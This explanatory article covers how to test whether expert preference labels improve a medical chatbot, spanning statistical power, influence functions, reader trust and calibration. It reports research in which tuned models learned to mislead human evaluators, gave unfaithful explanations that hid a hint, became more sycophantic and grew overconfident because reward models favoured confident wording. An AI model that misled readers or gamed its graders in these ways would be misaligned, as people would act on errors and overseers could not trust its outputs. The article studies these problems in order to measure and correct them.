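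A second grader model isn't independent enough to check what the expert labels changed. Gehrmann cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The problem extends to a second grader that shares the first one's weaknesses, because a policy that exploits one will often exploit the other. In his test of whether an article supports a summary, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed with each other on 89% of items, while human raters had agreed on 73%. Yet both models predicted the human labels less well than a model trained for the task.

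Even new experts may simply prefer shorter answers. The developer can check by fitting

log-odds(expert version wins) = a + b × (difference in length)

Here a measures the preference for the expert version when both answers have the same length. If the expert version wins 60% of comparisons overall but a corresponds to a win rate of only 51%, most of its advantage is associated with length. Shorter answers may still be an improvement, but they aren't evidence that the model learned any pharmacology.

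### How many comparisons the test needs

If the versions are equally good, each should win half of the decisive comparisons, meaning those that don't end in a tie. With the usual 5% two-sided significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate p, the number of decisive comparisons needed is

n = [ (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5) ]²

| True win rate | Decisive comparisons | Total, if 26% are ties | Expert time at three minutes each |
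|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | about 30 | about 40 | 2 hours |
| 60% | about 195 | about 264 | 13 hours |
| 55% | about 780 | about 1,054 | 53 hours |

At the same speed, labelling the 200 training pairs takes only ten hours, so the test can need more expert time than the training did. Because these figures cover just one comparison between two versions, the developer should decide beforehand which comparison matters most, usually expert labels against crowd labels.

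The formula also assumes independent judgements. If ten pharmacists each make 20 comparisons, and judgements by the same person have a correlation of 0.05, the developer needs nearly twice as many comparisons as the formula gives. The true win rate can also vary between seeds. If its standard deviation is five points, testing one seed leaves a five-point standard error however many comparisons the experts make. Dividing the comparisons among three seeds reduces this error to about three points.

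Choosing the right prompts saves the most time. Suppose the labels improved answers only on questions about drug interactions, which make up a fifth of the prompts. If the expert version wins 75% of the time on those questions, it wins 55% of the time across all prompts. Detecting the improvement takes about 780 decisive comparisons across all prompts, but only about 30 on the interaction questions alone. The developer has to choose these prompts before seeing any results, and can then claim an improvement only for that kind of question.

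### Finding the labels that matter

If four pharmacists supplied the 200 labels, the improvement may come from only one pharmacist's labels. The developer can check by retraining four times, leaving out a different pharmacist's labels each time. Each run then has 50 fewer pairs, so the developer should compare it with runs that leave out 50 random pairs. If the improvement disappears only when one particular pharmacist's labels are left out, someone should read those labels. She may be the only one of the four who knows the latest guidance, or she may have strong tastes that the test panel happened to share.

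Doing the same for each label would take 200 training runs. Influence functions estimate the effects without retraining, by calculating how a slightly greater weight on one pair would change the loss on a separate validation set:

influence of pair i = −∇L_val · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ_i

The first term describes how the validation loss changes with the model's parameters, and the last term does the same for pair i's loss. H is the curvature of the training loss. A positive value means that giving the pair more weight would raise the validation loss. If pharmacists labelled the validation set, the pair's label probably conflicts with their judgement.

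In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether influence scores could identify biased labels in reward-model training data. They took 15,000 pairs from a public dataset of conversations and reversed 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers. With a validation set in which the concise answer was better, influence scores ranked a reversed label above an unreversed one 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for most other methods. For labels reversed to favour flattering or overly agreeable answers, the figure for influence scores was 71%.

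They then applied the method to the original labels. People checked the 100 most suspicious labels and judged 47 wrong, compared with 13 in a random sample of 100. But they judged 38 of the suspicious labels correct and 15 ties, so a pharmacist should read flagged labels before anyone changes them.

The method worked with as few as 50 validation pairs, which suits a developer with little expert time. But the pairs have to resemble the training data. When the validation set came from another dataset, the 80% fell to 62%. Min and colleagues also simulated an expert, Alice, whose labels helped a non-expert, Bob, correct how he weighed qualities such as correctness and verbosity. Bob's agreement with her rose by 15.8%. Both used the same underlying scores for each quality, though, so Bob never had to recognize an error he didn't understand, which a crowd worker would have to do with warfarin.

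Influence scores are estimates, and *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which they poorly matched the effects of actually removing or reweighting data. The developer should therefore test the scores by changing the flagged labels and retraining. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) ran this kind of test after tracing an unsafe behaviour to its training pairs with a different method, based on a model's internal activity. Removing 30,000 of the 378,341 pairs reduced the behaviour by 63%, and reversing the labels on those 30,000 instead reduced it by 78%.

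Sometimes no small set of labels is decisive. Blank and colleagues used the same method to study a model's tendency to give in to users, and removing 60,000 pairs didn't reduce it.

The final comparison deserves a similar check, to see whether a few votes decide the result. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for small sets of votes whose removal would change the top-ranked model. On Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote, removing 2 of 57,477 votes was enough. On MT-Bench, it took 92 of 3,355, or 2.7%. They suggest that MT-Bench's expert annotators and carefully designed questions explain the difference. But a similar gap appeared when language models did the judging, with 1.7% of votes removed on MT-Bench and only 0.02% on Chatbot Arena. Most of the difference therefore probably comes from the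 questions and the models compared.

Suppose the expert version wins 117 of 195 comparisons (60%) in the pharmacists' test. The result would no longer be statistically significant if 13 of those wins were removed. If all 13 came from one pharmacist or concerned one drug, the result's significance would depend on that pharmacist or drug, which the overall win rate doesn't show.

### Side effects outside the pharmacists' subject

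Expert labels can also change behaviour that nobody meant to train. The developer should measure the same things in every version:

| Side effect | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Length | Words per answer |
| Hedging | Qualifications in answers to questions with a settled answer |
| Refusals | Answerable questions that the model declines or only refers to a professional |
| Jargon | Technical terms that the answer doesn't explain |
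| Other subjects | Blind comparisons on topics such as tax, with judges who know them |

If refusals rise just as much in the crowd version, the pharmacists' expertise is not the cause.

To judge performance on other subjects, the developer should compare each result with the starting model's, because the gap between familiar and unfamiliar material can mislead. In the study by Karouzos and colleagues, a model tuned with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts beat the human reference in 89.9% of comparisons on such posts, but in only 58.1% on news articles. Before DPO, it had won 36.1% on news. GRPO left a gap of only 3.8 points, but its result on news was almost the same, at 58.8%. DPO had the larger gap because it did better on Reddit posts, without doing noticeably worse on news.

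A general grader may also miss a change in style. Karouzos and colleagues tuned models on answers to engineering questions and then asked them about cooking. Some answers treated roasting a turkey as a problem of heat and fat, and a general grader still rated them helpful. With a grader told to penalize the wrong field's style, the win rates of models trained only on engineering were three to four points lower. Similarly, a chatbot tuned on pharmacists' judgements could start answering tax questions in the style of a drug leaflet.

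Preference tuning can change behaviour that none of the training pairs show. In the OLMo 3 training data that Blank and colleagues examined, no pair showed a model giving in to a mistaken user, yet the full DPO stage raised that behaviour from 12% to 32%. Much of the data paired a preferred answer from a large model with a rejected one from a small model, and the large model gave in 22.5 times as often as the small one. DPO seems to have passed this tendency on through answers about other subjects. If pharmacists usually prefer the stronger of two models, their labels could transfer its unrelated habits in the same way, which is a good reason to have one model write both answers.

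Blank and colleagues needed at least 75,000 pairs to reproduce the full effect, so 200 pairs would probably do much less. But other studies show behaviour spreading from narrow training data. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) trained models to support particular teams and found that their political answers changed, although it asked only nine questions and could not explain the changes. This spread can also be welcome. When *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) trained a model to match survey responses on one topic, the model also matched responses better on nearly every other topic.

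Gentler training may not keep the change within the pharmacists' subject. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found that how much a behaviour spread to another subject depended closely on how much the model had learned in the original one. Ordinary changes to training settings generally reduced the spread only by also reducing the intended learning. The developer therefore has to test other subjects directly, and a small test can miss a rare problem. If 100 tax questions produce no serious new errors, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

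## Measuring whether readers find the model more credible, and whether they should

The pharmacists in the final comparison can tell whether the tuned chatbot's answers are right, but the man with the sore knee has only the text to go on. Tuning may have changed how the answers read more than it changed their pharmacological content. So a developer who wants to know whether expert feedback made the model more credible has to test readers like him, and then check whether the answers they believed were right.

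### Four things people mean by trust

| Measure | How to collect it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Stated trust | The reader rates the answer's trustworthiness from 1 to 5 | Whether he would act on it |
| Willingness to act | The reader says whether he would take ibuprofen tonight | Whether he really would |
| Actual reliance | The reader answers the question himself before and after seeing the model's answer, with a bonus for being right | Whether the model's answer deserved to change his mind |
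| Discrimination | The researcher compares how often readers accept right and wrong answers | Whether readers accept too much or too little overall |

Stated trust is the easiest of these to measure and the furthest from what people do. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured donations of real money instead. People chatted with either an AI or a professional canvasser, then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered another chance to donate and could no longer detect either effect. What people do a few minutes after reading an answer may therefore be weak evidence of what they do later.

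Only discrimination depends on whether the answers are right. A common score for it is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a reader gives a higher confidence rating to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. A reader who guesses scores 0.5, and a perfect judge scores 1.

### More acceptance at the same accuracy

Suppose the chatbot is right 75% of the time, both before and after tuning. Before tuning, readers accept 70% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. After tuning, they accept 85% of the right answers and 65% of the wrong ones.

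| Per 100 answers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right and accepted | 52.5 | 63.75 |
| Wrong and accepted | 10 | 16.25 |
| All accepted | 62.5 | 80 |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 16% | 20.3% |

Acceptance rises by 17.5 points, but an answer that a reader believes is now more likely to be wrong. A survey of trust would look like a success because it would show only the rise in acceptance.

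For every 100 answers, readers accept 11.25 more right ones and 6.25 more wrong ones. They are worse off overall if believing a wrong answer does more than 1.8 times as much harm as believing a right one does good (11.25 / 6.25). On the warfarin question, where the harm is a serious bleed, the ratio is surely higher than that.

A single score for readers' judgement can hide the problem. Readers in the example judge 67.5% of answers correctly before tuning (52.5% are right answers they accept and 15% are wrong answers they reject) and 72.5% afterwards. This increase doesn't show that they have become better judges, because someone who accepted every answer would score 75%, the share of answers that are right.

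Before tuning, the odds that readers accept a right answer are 3.5 times the odds that they accept a wrong one. After tuning, the ratio is 3.05. If it had stayed at 3.5, readers who accept 65% of wrong answers would accept 87% of right ones, and they actually accept 85%. So these readers have become much more lenient but only slightly worse at telling right from wrong.

More trust can also be deserved. If a is the model's accuracy, and readers accept a share r of right answers and w of wrong ones, then

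share of accepted answers that are wrong = (1 − a)·w / [a·r + (1 − a)·w]

With the new acceptance rates, accuracy has to rise from 75% to 80% to bring this share back to 16%. If accuracy rises to 85%, the share falls to 12%, and readers are right to trust the model more.

### Learning an expert's manner

A pharmacist's preference label records which answer she would choose, given what she knows. A patient doesn't know those things, so the pharmacist's label can't show which answer he would believe. A thousand more labels from her would only measure her own preference more precisely.

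Training on the expert's labels can still change what a reader believes, because the model learns her manner along with her judgement. Suppose the winning answers in 150 of the 200 expert pairs name a mechanism and give exact figures, but only 10 pairs are about blood thinners. The model then gets far more examples of her manner than of the facts that matter for warfarin. Asked about taking ibuprofen with warfarin, it might write, "A three-day course is acceptable provided your INR stays below 3." The INR measures how slowly blood clots. The advice sounds like a pharmacist's, but ibuprofen can cause a stomach bleed even when the INR is below 3.

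Readers seem to respond to this sort of detail. In experiments on political opinions, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI models changed people's minds more than champion debaters did. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length, it made about 12 and lost its advantage over the debaters, whom they had coached by then. Across 13 experimental conditions, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did (R² of 0.89 against 0.75). How much people thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false, with a correlation of 0.05. The researchers had told these models to persuade, which is not what medical chatbots are asked to do, and a comparison across 13 conditions can't prove that the number of claims caused the persuasion.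 But the results suggest that specific-sounding statements convince people who can't check them.

A careful explanation isn't good evidence either. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial models 100 medical exam questions with a hint that pointed to a wrong option. The models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. Two of them almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and the third mentioned it about half the time. A reader who checked an explanation would usually have been checking reasoning that didn't produce the answer.

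### Did tuning teach models to mislead?

Wen and colleagues provide the best-known evidence that preference tuning makes wrong answers more convincing. Their question-answering results appeared earlier, but they also tuned a model to write programs. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to judge each program, and could run it and write their own tests. On both tasks, the evaluators didn't know which model had produced an answer and never saw the same question twice.

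| | Questions, general reward | Questions, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 40.8% to 48.2% | 42.9% to 58.5% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 46.7% to 70.2% | 41.0% to 65.1% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The last row covers only questions that both the original and the tuned model got wrong, so a change in the difficulty of the errors can't explain that row's result. The tuned question-answering model produced more convincing fabricated evidence and fewer contradictions. The tuned programming model produced tangled code that passed the few simple tests people tried.

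Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a serious objection to these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They read the project's code and found that it cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model wasn't given the stories at all. The original paper mentions neither limitation. The policy couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the reward model couldn't have identified a correct answer, so training could only make the answers more plausible.

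Chandna and colleagues then reran the general-reward version with full stories, a newer model and written reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training instead of staying flat. They didn't rerun the other two settings or repeat the human study, so we don't know how readers would have judged the repaired model. *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original team, who argue that common training software also truncates text and that real annotators in a hurry can't check long documents either.

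The critique is convincing about the size of the effect, so Wen's percentages shouldn't be used to predict the effects of ordinary preference tuning. But the two experiments together are informative about expert feedback, because training went wrong when the reward came from a judge who couldn't check the facts and went well when both the judge and the model had the text. A pharmacist who skims and picks whatever sounds professional is closer to the first case, despite her degree, while one who looks up the drug interaction before choosing is closer to the second.

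### How well readers spot wrong answers

Readers are poor at judging whether a model's answer is right, even when the model has had no special tuning. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a model's answer was right. Each person judged 40 answers to exam or trivia questions, with only the model's explanation to go on. With ordinary explanations, readers' AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained useful information about errors that the explanations didn't convey.

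In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The phrase "I am not sure" lowered readers' confidence, as it should. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, readers were better at telling which answers were correct.

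Their decisions didn't improve, though. On the exam questions, participants also had to give their own answer, which measured how much they actually relied on the model. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. People who know nothing about a subject may learn from a model's "not sure" that they should doubt its answer, but they still have no better one. The models are old now, and the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so readers' overconfidence was probably larger than in normal use.

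Medical advice gives a similar picture. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, a study that the journal *NEJM AI* published in 2025, took 150 patients' questions from an online health service and had GPT-3 answer them. Four physicians rated the accuracy of its answers. In the main experiment, 96 lay readers each saw ten answers without knowing who wrote them:

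| Source of the answer | Judged valid | Trustworthiness (1–5) | Would follow the advice (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |

Readers trusted the accurate AI answers significantly more than the doctors' answers, but their willingness to follow the advice didn't differ significantly between the three groups. It is worrying that judged validity differed by only 8 points between high-accuracy and low-accuracy answers.

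The finding is less worrying than the paper's title suggests. An answer counted as low accuracy if three physicians marked it "maybe" accurate and the fourth marked it accurate, so readers who accepted such an answer weren't necessarily wrong. Six other physicians, who didn't know whether a doctor or the AI had written each answer, found no significant difference in accuracy between the doctors' answers and the AI's.

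Two other studies had experts and lay people rate the same answers. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026), which covers problems such as stalking through a phone, lay participants' ratings didn't differ significantly between answers that experts judged perfect and imperfect. Lay readers did better in *What Users Cannot See*, the study of emotional support. Across 60 replies and three qualities, the average lay rating agreed moderately with the average expert rating (kappas from 0.41 to 0.53). But averaging removes much of the noise in individual ratings, so these figures don't show how well a single patient reading about warfarin would judge an answer.

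### Telling readers that experts trained the model

A developer can also affect trust without changing the answers, by adding a line such as "Pharmacists helped train this system." *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?* (Chen and Sundar, 2023) is the closest test of such a line. Chen and Sundar showed 430 people a prototype of an image-classification system and varied both the quality of the labels on its training data and who had supplied them. According to Penn State, where Sundar works, high-quality labelling made people regard the data as credible and trust the system more. When the system then showed signs of bias, some aspects of their trust fell but others stayed high. So information about training data can keep trust high when the system's behaviour should have reduced it. A claim about credentials may not have the same effect for a chatbot, because the quality of labels is different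 from the qualifications of the people who supply them.

Studies of human and AI authorship suggest the effect would be modest. In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), text labelled as human scored 3.80 for trust and text labelled as AI 3.67. The text itself mattered more. AI-written text scored 3.85 and human-written text 3.62, whatever the label. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) tested mixed labels on arguments that might contain fallacies. Readers trusted "human with AI assistance" more than "AI", but they did not trust "AI with human assistance" significantly more than "AI" (p = 0.85). An expert-trained chatbot is closer to "AI with human assistance".

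The label would be harmless if it raised trust only in accurate answers. Shekar's team found a hint of this when they told 100 other readers that the answers came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI. The "doctor" label raised trust in accurate AI answers but had no significant effect on trust in inaccurate ones. However, the readers rated only ten answers each, so with three labels and three kinds of answer, there were about 110 ratings per combination, too few to conclude that the label has no effect on trust in inaccurate answers.

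No published study seems to have varied the number of expert labels used in training and then measured readers' trust. The claim that a few hundred expert labels make a model more credible to lay readers is therefore an inference from evidence that tuning changes how answers read and separate evidence that how answers read changes what people believe. Both steps are plausible, but nobody has measured the size of the combined effect or whether it is the same for right and wrong answers.

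### A study the developer can run

The study needs the tuned and untuned models, right and wrong answers from each, lay and expert readers, and a randomized label.

1. Sample repeated answers to 60 questions about medicines from both models. Have pharmacists who supplied no training labels check them against references, and keep one right and one wrong answer per model for each question.
2. Recruit 200 lay readers, and 20 more pharmacists who neither labelled training pairs nor checked the answers. Show each reader 20 of the questions with one answer to each, five of every kind, in random order.
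3. Tell a random half of each group, "Pharmacists helped train this AI system." Tell the other half only that the answers come from an AI system.
4. Ask each reader what he would do before he sees the answer and again afterwards. Then ask for a trust rating and the probability that the answer is right.
5. Pay a bonus of 1 − (p − y)² for the probability p, where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A reader who believes the chance is 70% earns the most on average by saying 70%. Wen's payments discouraged evaluators from answering "50%", so their confidence ratings are hard to interpret.

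A reader counts as accepting an answer if his second decision follows it. The developer can then fit

log-odds(accept) = a + b·tuned + c·right + d·(tuned × right) + e·label + f·(label × right)

with allowances for differences between readers and between questions. Here b is the effect of tuning on wrong answers and d is the change in discrimination. In the worked example, b is 1.02 and d is −0.14. The coefficients e and f do the same for the label. The developer should fit the model separately for lay readers and pharmacists, and expect d and f to need far more readers than b and e.

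| Result for lay readers | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| They accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones | Tuning made errors easier to spot |
| They accept more of both | The model sounds more convincing |
| They accept fewer of both | The model hedges more, or reads worse |
| The label raises acceptance of both | Readers trust the credential instead of the answer |

Adding the version tuned on crowd labels as a third model would show whether any of this comes from the experts.

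The pharmacists' results also matter for training. If the pharmacists reject the wrong answers that lay readers accept, more expert labels can still correct those errors. If they too accept more wrong answers from the tuned model, it has learned to write errors that experts miss. More quick labels of the same kind would then make the problem worse, and the developer should pay for slower judgements made with references to hand.

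Some details could spoil the comparison. Half of the answers in this study are wrong, against a quarter in the worked example, so some readers may become unusually suspicious. A smaller group could see the normal mix as a check. The first step removes questions that a model never gets wrong, so the developer should measure each model's accuracy on a random sample of ordinary questions and use that figure in the formula for the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Both models should answer questions on the same subject, because trust varies by subject. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), readers rated medical text at 4.15 and financial text at 3.85. If the tuned answers are longer, an editor could trim some of them to the length of the untuned ones to measure how much of the extra trust comes from length.

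The label is false when it appears on the untuned model's answers, and half of the medical advice is wrong. The developer should therefore exclude people who take the drugs in question, and should tell every reader the truth about the label and give them the correct answers before they leave.

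## Measuring calibration with few expert labels

A chatbot's confidence estimates would help readers who can't check the pharmacology, provided that the estimates match how often its answers are correct. Pharmacists can test this by checking a few hundred answers, but with so few, a well-calibrated model can look badly calibrated by chance. Mistakes in the pharmacists' labels distort the result further.

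### What can be calibrated

Both the reward model and the policy produce probabilities, and the policy can express confidence in numbers or in words. A developer might therefore test any of these:

| Quantity | Example | What the experts supply |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model's preference probabilities | An 80% chance that experts prefer the warning | Votes on which answer is better |
| The policy's stated confidence | "I'm 90% sure" | A verdict on whether each answer is right |
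| The policy's hedging words | "This is probably safe" | A verdict on whether each answer is right |

A good result on one of these doesn't imply a good result on the others. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites a 2023 study in which preference tuning worsened the calibration of a model's internal probabilities but improved the calibration of its stated percentages. It also cites research showing that models tend not to hedge in words, and that when they comment on their certainty, they mostly use phrases that strengthen the claim.

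Hedging words are the hardest to test because "probably" has no number attached. The developer can ask a group of readers what probability each phrase conveys to them, then use the average as the model's stated confidence. A simpler test is to check whether answers with "definitely" are right more often than answers with "probably". Someone also has to separate words that express doubt about the answer from words that describe how often something happens in patients. In "Ibuprofen usually causes no bleeding", "usually" describes how often bleeding happens, and a model could be completely sure of the statement.

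### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), the developer sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, then compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that are right:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. If a model assigns 90% confidence to 60 answers and gets 48 right (80%), and assigns 60% confidence to 40 answers and gets 26 right (65%), its ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, or 8 percentage points.

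The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between the stated confidence q and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/N) · Σ (q_i − y_i)²

Lower is better. A wrong answer at 90% confidence adds 0.81 to the sum and a right one adds 0.01, so the model in the example scores 0.194. If an answer's true chance of being right is p, its expected Brier score is

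(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is zero only when the stated confidence equals the true chance, so a model gets its best expected score by reporting its real uncertainty. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. The trust study used the same rule to set readers' bonuses.

ECE and the Brier score can rank models differently. Suppose one model assigns 80% confidence to every answer and is right 80% of the time. Another assigns 100% to half of its answers and 60% to the rest, and is right at those rates. Both have an ECE of zero, but the first has a Brier score of 0.16 and the second 0.12. The second is more useful because a reader knows which answers to check. But the Brier score also improves when a model gets more answers right, so the developer should report accuracy and ECE alongside it.

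### What chance does to 200 checked answers

If a perfectly calibrated model's stated confidences are all close to 80%, and we sort 200 checked answers into ten bins of 20, then on average 16 answers in each bin are right. By chance, that number varies with a standard deviation of √(20 × 0.8 × 0.2), or 1.8 answers, which is 9 percentage points. A bin's accuracy is typically about 7 points above or below 80%.

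ECE ignores the direction of each error, so an excess in one bin doesn't cancel a shortfall in another. The model's measured ECE is therefore about 7 points even though its true error is zero. Using fewer bins reduces the problem:

| Bins | Answers per bin | Average ECE of a perfectly calibrated model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | about 7 points |
| 5 | 40 | about 5 points |
| 2 | 100 | about 3 points |
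| 1 | 200 | about 2 points |

With ten bins, the pharmacists would need to check about 10,000 answers to bring this chance error down to 1 point. The ECE also varies between samples, with a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. If the untuned chatbot has an ECE of 5 points and the tuned one has an ECE of 9, both could be perfectly calibrated.

Fewer bins can hide errors, though. If a model gives 70% confidence for half its answers and 90% for the other half, but is right 80% of the time in each half, its confidence is always off by 10 points. In a single bin, these errors cancel and the ECE is zero. Two to five bins are a reasonable compromise for 200 answers, as long as the developer chooses them before seeing the results.

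The most reliable single number is probably the confidence gap, which is the average stated confidence minus the accuracy. With 200 answers and an accuracy of about 80%, its standard error is 2.8 points, so this sample is usually enough to detect overconfidence of 8 points or more. To get an interval with the bootstrap, the developer can draw 200 answers at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, recalculate the gap, and do this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results give the interval. If each question has several answers, the developer should draw whole questions with all their answers, since answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together.

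The bootstrap works equally well for the difference between two models' Brier scores, but badly for ECE. Resampling adds random variation to what is already in the sample, so for the perfectly calibrated model above, the resampled ECEs average about 10 points instead of 7. It is better to simulate a perfectly calibrated model. The developer randomly marks each answer right or wrong, using its stated confidence as the probability of being right, then calculates the ECE, and repeats this many times. In the ten-bin example, about 5% of the simulated ECEs exceed 10 points, so a measured ECE of 9 points is no evidence of miscalibration.

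### When the experts' labels are wrong

More answers reduce the effect of luck but not the effect of wrong labels. If experts mislabel a share e of answers at random, and a share a of the answers is truly right, then

share that appears right = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

With a at 90% and e at 10%, this is 0.81 + 0.01, or 82%. A model that is right on 90% of the answers it gives 90% confidence therefore appears overconfident by 8 points, however many answers the pharmacists check. Even flawless answers would appear right only 90% of the time, so a calibration chart should show that ceiling next to the model's results.

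Competent experts can still have a 10% error rate. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models an annotator who judges some items carefully and flips a coin on the others. A pharmacist who is always right when careful but flips a coin on one answer in five gets 10% of all answers wrong. The paper also cites several studies that put the noise in many preference datasets above 20%, though preferences are noisier than verdicts on facts.

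Errors in expert labels that aren't random can make an overconfident model look well calibrated. Suppose a hurried pharmacist accepts every right answer and also 30% of the wrong ones, because they sound professional. A model that is right 60% of the time then appears to be right 72% of the time. If its stated confidence is 72%, it looks perfectly calibrated even though it is overconfident by 12 percentage points.

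It helps to have two pharmacists check every answer independently, without seeing the model's stated confidence. If each is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, they disagree on 18% of the answers, or 36 out of 200. An adjudicator with reference works then settles those 36. If the adjudicator is always right, the only remaining errors are the 1% of answers on which both pharmacists were wrong, and a true accuracy of 90% is measured as 89.2%. This takes 436 judgements. A majority vote of three pharmacists takes 600 and measures the same accuracy as 87.8%. Neither method catches an outdated belief that all the pharmacists share.

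The developer could also correct the result by solving the formula for a, but this is risky when the error rate is uncertain. If 82% of answers appear right, an error rate of 10% implies a true accuracy of 90%, and an error rate of 5% implies about 86%.

Adjudication only makes sense when a question has a right answer. If pharmacists still disagree after reading the references, the developer should report those questions separately, with the share of pharmacists who accepted each answer. A model that assigns 95% confidence to an answer that four in ten pharmacists reject is overconfident, because pharmacists as a group are less certain than that.

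### Comparing a reward model with expert votes

A well-calibrated reward model predicts how experts split in their preferences. If eight in ten pharmacists prefer the warning about ibuprofen, the model gives the warning an 80% chance of being preferred. This probability determines the reward gap used in training. An 80% preference corresponds to a gap of 1.4 and a 95% preference to a gap of 2.9, so an overconfident reward model changes the policy more than the experts' votes justify.

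*RewardUQ* (2026) compared the ECE of several methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty. At two model sizes, every method had an ECE below 0.1 on RewardBench, a standard test. Smaller models gave more probabilities near 50% and were slightly overconfident when they did favour one answer. But the test compares each prediction with a single label for the better answer, so a low ECE doesn't show that the probabilities match how often experts agree.

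Keeping only the majority vote can hide a large calibration error. If eight in ten pharmacists choose the warning on every pair, a reward model that always gives the warning a 100% chance of being preferred has an expected calibration error of zero against the majority labels, but is 20 points too high against the individual votes. The developer should therefore test against individual votes. One vote per pair is enough to estimate average calibration if the pharmacist is chosen at random. For a fixed number of votes, covering more pairs is better than collecting more votes on each.

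A second vote on some of the pairs is still useful because it shows how well any reward model could do. When pharmacists split 80 to 20, two of them agree only 68% of the time, and even a perfect reward model agrees with a randomly chosen pharmacist only 80% of the time. Its Brier score against single votes can't fall below 0.16. An accuracy of 78% is therefore nearly perfect, but it will look mediocre if the report doesn't mention the 80% limit.

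### How preference tuning makes models overconfident

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) investigated the reward model as a possible cause of overconfidence. They first compared two pairs of public models, each pair with one version from before preference tuning and one from after. They asked each model to rate its confidence from 0 to 10 on multiple-choice questions. The tuned versions gave mostly high ratings, while the earlier ones used more of the scale.

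They then took answers from RewardBench and added a random confidence score to each, either low (0 to 3) or high (7 to 10). When they showed a reward model the same answer with a high score and with a low one, it consistently preferred the version with the high score, even for answers the dataset marked as the worse of the pair. A DPO model did the same. Since the two versions were otherwise identical, answer quality can't explain the preference.

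A modest bias of this kind can make a policy's confidence much less informative. Suppose a policy is right 70% of the time and marks 80% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones "high confidence". A high-confidence answer is then right 86% of the time. If the reward model gives high confidence an extra 0.5 points and β is 0.25, tuning multiplies the odds of marking an answer "high confidence" by exp(0.5/0.25), or about 7.4. The policy's accuracy doesn't change, but it now marks 97% of right answers and 76% of wrong ones "high confidence", so a high-confidence answer is right only 75% of the time.

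Leng and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report as early evidence that tuned models are overconfident, possibly because tuning concentrates their probabilities on fewer answers. GPT-4 is now an old model, and its loss of calibration after tuning is not evidence about current models.

#### Two ways to correct the reward

The first fix continues the reward model's training with four versions of each preference pair, the chosen and rejected answers with high and low confidence attached:

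L = −log sigmoid(r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low)) − log sigmoid(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high))

This teaches the reward model to prefer high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones. It needs no new labels. The second fix leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score during training:

adjusted reward = r + 2 · (r − r_avg) · (s − 0.5)

Here r is the score of the answer without its confidence statement, r_avg is a running average of these scores, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. If the policy says "90% sure", an answer that scores 1.0 above average gains 0.8, and one that scores 1.0 below average loses 0.8.

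Leng's team tested both fixes with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. These are the ECEs for Llama3-8B when it answered directly, without written reasoning:

| Test | Before PPO | Ordinary PPO | Retrained reward model | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
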